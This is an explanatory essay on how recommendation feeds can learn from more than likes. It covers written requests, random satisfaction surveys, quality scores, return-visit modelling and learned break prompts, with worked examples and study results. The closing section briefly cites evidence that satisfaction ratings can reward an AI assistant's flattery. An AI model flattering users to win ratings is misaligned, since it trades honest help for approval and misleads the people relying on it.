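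A video counts as "wanted" here if it matched a request, even if the person wasn't glad to have watched it. Participants mostly asked for topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and seldom made requests about how long or how compulsively they scrolled. Most of them came from a university, and the ten-day study was too short to show whether they would keep answering the prompts once the novelty wore off.

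### Written instructions to a feed

Compass works around a platform's algorithm from outside. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, put written requests into the ranking formula itself:

score = usual score + *w* × *v*

The usual score combines predicted reactions, as on X. The term *v* is a prediction of how well an item satisfies the person's request, and *w* is the weight on that prediction.

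Suppose a gossip clip has a usual score of 0.8 and a documentary 0.5. Ruth writes "more documentaries", which gives the clip a *v* of 0.1 and the documentary 0.9. With *w* at 0.2, the clip still wins by 0.82 to 0.68, but with *w* at 0.5, the documentary wins by 0.95 to 0.85. The two tie when *w* is 0.375. Below that weight, her request raises the documentary's score, but the clip still ranks first. Platforms usually set such weights through A/B tests, and a company that judged those tests by engagement might choose a low weight. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform could let users set the balance themselves.

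Having a large language model judge millions of items against each request would be far too slow. The researchers instead had one judge films against requests written by another model, which gave them 220,000 examples for training a faster model. The faster model turns each request and each film into a list of numbers, then compares the two lists to get *v*, in the same way that Piki matches listeners with songs. The system can prepare the films' numbers in advance, so a new request needs only one run of this model. In the researchers' experiments, ranking the films separately by usual score and by *v* and then combining the rankings worked better than adding the raw scores.

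Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, spent eight minutes with filters for genre and decade, and eight with the same filters plus written requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing what they wanted at 3.2 with filters alone and 6.2 with written requests added, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 4.9 and 5.7. With written requests, the share of recommended films they had already seen fell from 15% to 5%. The share they marked as interesting rose from 14% to 16%, which was not a significant difference.

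Each person tried both versions, so differences in taste between people matter less than in the Compass trial. But Letterboxd users tend to be film enthusiasts who can describe what they like, and "a good film about food" is an easier request than "stop me from wasting my evening". The language models' training data probably covered most of these films, but it wouldn't cover a video posted an hour ago. The researchers didn't test whether people still wanted the results of a request a week later. The method also can't handle a request about the whole feed, such as half comedy and half news.

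The platform controls these studies describe are simpler. TikTok lets people block specific content by keyword or refresh the whole feed. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform for sharing posts and videos, lets people choose topics or turn personalisation off. Three of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had turned it off, then turned it back on because the feed became much less relevant. On Bluesky, researchers have used language models to create feeds on request.

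### How many people use these controls?

The answer depends on what counts as a control and whether researchers count actions or ask people about them.

| Control or tactic | Group | Use |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not recommend" or "Report" | Kuaishou users over one month | About 29% at least once |
| "Not interested" | 34 people interviewed by Li and colleagues | 21 people |
| Choosing topics of interest | The same 34 | 3 people |
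| Turning personalisation off | The same 34 | 3 people, all temporarily |
| Any deliberate steering | Participants in the music experiment | About 47%, by their own account |
| Steering the feed again by hand | 7 people with the simpler version of Compass | Fewer than 2 times each in ten days |

The Kuaishou figure is the most reliable, because it comes from records of what people did on a working app. Li et al. looked for active users, most of them aged 18 to 25, so their figures are probably higher than the general public's. Barua et al. and Carroll et al. both describe existing controls as rarely used, but neither gives a rate. Barua et al. add that only a small fraction of people build their own feed on platforms that allow it.

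The Compass trial suggests that people may rarely use controls even when their feeds don't match what they want, so low use doesn't necessarily mean that they are content. People with the simpler version of the extension had written down what they wanted, but only a fifth of their videos matched it. They could have steered the feed again with one button on a separate page, but they rarely did, and one of them forgot that the extension was there.

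## Which additional signals make up for the weaknesses of one bit?

Survey answers are the best-supported additional signal so far. Meta, TikTok, Kuaishou and YouTube have all trained feeds on them, and Meta reports that people also came back more often. Designers can also add quality scores, the timing of return visits, or prompts to take a break. The methods below for learning from return visits and timing breaks have been tested only in simulations.

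### Asking about a random sample of videos

Likes come from people who choose to press a button, whereas a platform can pick at random whom to survey and about which video. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a survey on Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Each day, Meta selects some viewing sessions at random, asks "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and collects thousands of answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

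Meta reduces each survey answer to a yes or a no before training its User True Interest Survey model on it. The label carries at most one bit, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so any improvement has to come from the question and the sampling.

Meta had previously used simple rules to guess which videos matched people's interests. It compared both methods with real survey answers.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
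|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos marked as a match that were one | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the answers were positive. Guessing "no" for every video would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules were. Out of every 100 videos, the rules picked about 37, of which 18 were real matches, while the model picked about 41, of which 26 were real matches.

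The feed now gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted survey rating and demotes those with a low one. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports that more people kept using the product, but gives no figure.

The better ratings are the least surprising of these results, since Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same question. A stronger test would ask people a different question, such as whether they were glad they had spent the evening on Reels.

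### How a few thousand answers can score every video

Meta's main ranking model, trained on far more data than any survey could supply, already predicts how each person will react to each video. The survey model takes those predictions as inputs, so it mainly has to learn how they relate to people's survey answers.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, describe a similar model built at Meta for a large social media app:

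chance of a positive answer = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Each *x* is a prediction or a fact about the person and the video. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the same for everyone, and σ is the curve that turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the survey answers lead to this formula, with invented weights:

score = 1 × chance of finishing + 10 × chance of a like − 100 × chance of "not interested" − 1

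The main model predicts a 30% chance that Ruth will finish a documentary, a 12% chance that she will like it and a 0.05% chance that she will tap "not interested". These give a score of 0.45, which σ converts to a 61% chance of a positive survey answer. For a gossip clip, the three chances are 80%, 2% and 0.4%, so the score is −0.4 and the chance of a positive answer is 40%. The feed therefore chooses the documentary, although ranking by completion would have favored the clip. Ruth may never have seen a survey herself, but other people's answers set four of the numbers in this calculation, and her own reactions shaped the rest.

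The formula can't distinguish between people whose predicted reactions are the same. If Ruth regrets gossip clips and her friend doesn't, but both finish and like them equally often, the formula gives both the same score. Meta's model also uses information about content and behaviour, which may help distinguish some of these cases.

The accuracy of such predictions varies. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence from a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual posts. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Several had found that the same model worked better on some topics than others.

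### Who answers, and about which videos

Choosing people at random doesn't help much if most of them ignore the question. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and users answer fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which amounts to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

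*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a second model that TikTok uses to correct for some viewers being more likely to answer surveys than others. The model predicts how likely each viewer is to answer, using details such as how many surveys they have already submitted. Training then uses that probability for inverse-propensity weighting, which gives more weight to answers from viewers who were less likely to respond.

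Suppose TikTok shows 1,000 surveys, half to keen viewers who answer 10% of the time and half to reluctant ones who answer 2% of the time. The keen viewers like 70% of their videos and the reluctant ones 40%, so the true rate is 55%. TikTok gets 50 answers from the keen viewers, 35 of them positive, and 10 from the reluctant ones, 4 of them positive. The raw rate is 39 out of 60, or 65%. Dividing each group's positive answers by its response rate gives 35 / 0.1 + 4 / 0.02 = 550 out of 1,000, which matches the true rate of 55%.

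The correction works only if the people who answer have the same opinions as similar people who don't. If reluctant viewers answer mainly when a video annoys them, weighting those answers by 50 increases the error.

TikTok asks whether people liked a video and, in a separate survey, whether it was suitable for the platform. Its engineers trained the first part of the model to predict the answer "I don't like it", so that part mainly keeps unwanted videos out. After launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These results are useful because people made those complaints outside the survey.

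The platform also decides which videos to ask about. Kuaishou's questionnaire appears only after someone has watched 7 seconds or half of the video. This makes the answers better informed, but it leaves out most quick skips, so the platform can't learn which of those skips people would take back. The app that Bakhshi and colleagues studied asks about skipped videos too.

Questionnaire answers can easily have too little influence on a ranking model that trains on every view, because there is only about one answer per 10,000 views. Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave the questionnaire its own small set of weights inside the model, then used a version of DPO to move the main ranking towards what those weights had learned. Satisfaction rose in A/B tests, and Kuaishou adopted the method. As a check on the questionnaire, Li and colleagues at Kuaishou showed that people who answered "Satisfied"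 also engaged more than usual with the video. This is some evidence that the answers are reliable, though they are most valuable when they differ from what behaviour suggests.

### Choosing the question

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, each with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries. They first used people's activity, background and the content they saw to predict whether they would return the next day, and then added the answer to one question.

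| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| How well the video matched the person's interests | 78.2% |
| How likely the person was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference. It may work partly because it asks people to forecast their own behaviour. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully answer "very likely" after a mediocre video. The researchers adjusted for the previous 28 days of activity, which should remove much of this effect, but people may know about plans for tomorrow that aren't in their activity logs.

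Meta used the question about interests on Reels, where it reportedly improved retention. The two findings can both be right, because ranking with millions of predicted answers changes the whole feed, even if one answer about one video predicts little about what the user does the next day.

Bakhshi and colleagues then used predicted answers to the return question in a live ranking. In a 14-day A/B test, "not interested" taps fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. Sessions per person rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026, a tiny and barely significant gain. The researchers acknowledge that neither result shows a lasting benefit to users.

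The wording of survey questions also causes problems. Participants in the workshop said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube once dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Companies also test different wordings until the answers match a quality measure they already trust. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change.

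### Inferring satisfaction from return visits

A platform could avoid surveys by looking at when people come back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a satisfying visit keeps bringing a person back for a long time, while a merely compulsive one has a strong effect that soon fades.

They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Earthquakes and their aftershocks are a common example. The rate at which Ruth opens the app is a constant base rate plus, for each past visit,

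*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*t*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*t*)

Here *t* is the time since that visit. The first term is the compulsive pull and the second is the effect of satisfaction. Each *a* is the average number of extra visits that the earlier visit directly prompts, and each *b* is the rate at which the effect fades.

Suppose *b*₁ is 4 and *b*₂ is 1, with time in days. An evening of gossip has an *a*₁ of 0.4 and an *a*₂ of 0.1, and an evening of documentaries has the reverse.

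| Extra visits per day | After gossip | After documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| One day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total extra visits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An evening of gossip and an evening of documentaries each prompt half an extra visit on average, so a platform that only counted visits would rate them equally. But the gossip is more likely to prompt a visit at any given moment in the first 11 hours, and the documentaries are more likely to after that.

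In the full model, Ruth has two lists of numbers, one for what she finds compulsive and one for what she finds useful. Matching each list against the videos in a session gives that session's *a*₁ and *a*₂. The system searches for the lists that make her visiting times most probable, then recommends videos using only the list for what she finds useful.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this recovers the right values with enough data. The two effects must fade at different speeds, and Ruth's sessions must be varied enough to reveal each part of her taste. The content of her feed also must not depend on when she visited before, a condition that an ordinary feed breaks whenever it learns from her latest visit.

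The tests used simulated visits generated by the same model. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the system couldn't distinguish the two lists, but its errors shrank as the speeds diverged. Recommending by the second list gave the simulated person the highest possible satisfaction. Recommending by both lists together, a stand-in for recommending by engagement, gave about half as much, even when the two tastes conflicted only slightly.

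One of these experiments used about a million sessions to learn a single person's taste. If Ruth opened the app ten times a day, she would need 280 years to supply that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but this would bring back the problem of distinguishing Ruth from a friend who behaves the same way but has different regrets.

Habit raises a more basic objection. A fixed habit, such as opening the app on every train journey, does little harm because it becomes part of the base rate. Habits that the feed itself builds are the problem, and the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that scrolling is partly such a habit. If evenings of compulsive scrolling create a habit that fades slowly, the model will count that habit as satisfaction. Agarwal and colleagues state that they don't model long-term addictive use, where a person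 returns regardless of what the visits are like.

The opposite error is possible too. A good repair tutorial may leave Ruth with no reason to come back.

### Combining engagement with quality scores

Most platforms mix predicted engagement with other signals. One is a *quality score*, which rates a post the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait or as coming from a reliable source. Paid raters, trained classifiers or fixed rules can produce this score.

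Using quality scores in ranking often lowers engagement at first and raises it later. Facebook removed some of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users, including scores that demoted clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube made the opposite change and demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of a comparison group.

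A company that ran either test for two weeks would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. Test length also matters for the newer survey results. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although several platforms had seen a link privately. Meta's tests now provide some such evidence, but the one with published figures on visits lasted 14 days, too short to show whether the gain grows or disappears.

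Engagement is still useful. When Facebook and Instagram gave people roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Likes and views evidently help a feed find things that people will stay for. The extra signals are most useful for finding cases where time spent is misleading.

Two additional signals don't require asking users new questions. Facebook found that comments that drew reactions from people with different politics tended to be higher quality, so a platform can learn more from the same likes by noting who gave them. Facebook also added a prediction of negative feedback, such as tapping the X in the corner of a post. Ratings on "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%, even though people used negative reactions about 200 times less often than positive ones.

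The YouTube Shorts model that combines watch time, likes, dislikes and surveys shows why such rare signals help. Chang and colleagues found that liked and disliked videos scored about the same on how much people watched, but differed by 1.7 to 2 standard deviations on the score for positive or negative reactions, which the survey answers help to define.

Better ranking doesn't necessarily make people noticeably happier. According to the workshop, changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

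### Learning when to suggest a break

A platform can instead change when it stops showing Ruth things. Many apps let people set their own break reminders. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2022) propose learning the right number of breaks for each person.

The model uses ecologists' predator-prey equations, with app use as the predator and interest as the prey. Use grows while interest is high, but it also depletes interest. When interest runs out, use collapses until interest recovers. A break from the app lets interest recover, as a pause in hunting does for prey.

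If the platform answers a share *p* of Ruth's requests with a break, and *q* = 1 / (1 − *p*), then her long-run rate of requests is

(γ/δ) × *q* × (1 − (α/β) × *q*)

Here γ is how fast interest recovers and δ is how fast use depletes it. α is how quickly use declines by itself, and β is how strongly good recommendations increase use. The rate is highest when *p* = 1 − 2α/β, or when *p* = 0 if that value is negative.

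Suppose γ/δ is 10 and α/β is 0.4. Without breaks, Ruth makes 6 requests a day. The best *p* is 20%, which raises her requests to 6.25 a day. But a fifth of those requests now produce a break, so she watches 5 videos instead of 6. She may well prefer this, although a company that sells adverts between videos may not. For someone with an α/β of 0.6, the formula gives a best *p* of 0, meaning no breaks.

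Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated users whose tastes came from a million real film ratings. It raised long-term engagement by 5.98% compared with no breaks. A simple rule that triggered a break once use passed a threshold raised engagement by 5.74%, but only with the best threshold, chosen in hindsight. A slightly lower threshold made breaks harmful. The main benefit of learning was therefore avoiding the need to guess the threshold.

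The simulated users followed a version of the same equations, so the test can't show whether rest restores a real person's interest. Ruth might dismiss the prompt, or spend the break on another app. The system also still aims for engagement, so if she uses it most without breaks, it will never suggest one, even on evenings when she wishes it would.

### Comparing the options

The table adds written requests, such as those in Compass, for comparison.

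| Signal | Cost | Delay | Coverage | How someone could game it | What it assumes about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random surveys | Interruptions | Seconds | Few answers, but predictions for everyone | Creators could tailor videos to the predictions | Her answer reflects what she wants |
| Quality scores | Raters or classifiers | Months before the benefit appears | Every post, with one score for all viewers | Creators could imitate the features that score well | She shares the platform's standard |
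| Return visits | A long history of visits | Days to months | Everyone who has visited often | The platform could build habits or send more notifications | Satisfaction outlasts temptation |
| Learned breaks | Some lost viewing | Weeks of trial breaks | Everyone, after a trial on some users | The platform could time breaks to increase use | Rest restores her interest |
| Written requests | Effort from the user | Often the same day | Few people | Creators could mislabel videos | She can describe what she wants |

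Random surveys are harder to manipulate than buttons because users can't choose to be surveyed. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that Twitter users reported posts to help their own causes, and some platforms now limit how much one person's reports count.

Written requests carry far more than one bit, but most platforms in the workshop said that only a few percent of people used any control other than following accounts. A platform can reduce the effort by showing people the interests it has inferred and letting them correct the list, as in the system that *CLEAR* (2026) describes. Of the interests that people rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being personally interested in it.

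For a large feed, the strongest combination is probably random surveys for training and return visits over several months as a check, because the two signals fail for different reasons. People may give survey answers that flatter their self-image, but that wouldn't bring them back in three months. They may also return out of habit, even if they wouldn't say in a survey that the videos were worth watching. A small service would struggle to collect either signal and may do better with written requests.

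No combination of signals resolves every conflict. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became calmer but more one-sided. A penalty for shifting people's tastes addresses the system's influence on them, which none of the signals in the table measures.

### Have any of these been tested on assistants?

The survey tests all ran on feeds, and the studies of return visits and breaks used simulated feeds. Bakhshi and colleagues write that their approach could apply to other AI systems, but they don't report testing it on one. Assistant companies use related measures, though. OpenAI tracks whether people come back to ChatGPT, and Cursor checks whether Composer's edits stay in the code.

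Surveys about an assistant would need different timing from surveys about videos. Ruth can judge a video as soon as it ends, but when a chatbot reports that it has booked her flight, she hasn't yet seen everything she needs to judge the result. Her survey answer at that moment would have the same error as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Asking after the departure date would fix this, but the answers would arrive weeks later and there would probably be fewer of them.

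The question would have to change too, because the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that satisfaction ratings can reward flattery even over time. Asking what happened would be safer, such as whether Ruth had a seat or whether she and her sister were speaking again.
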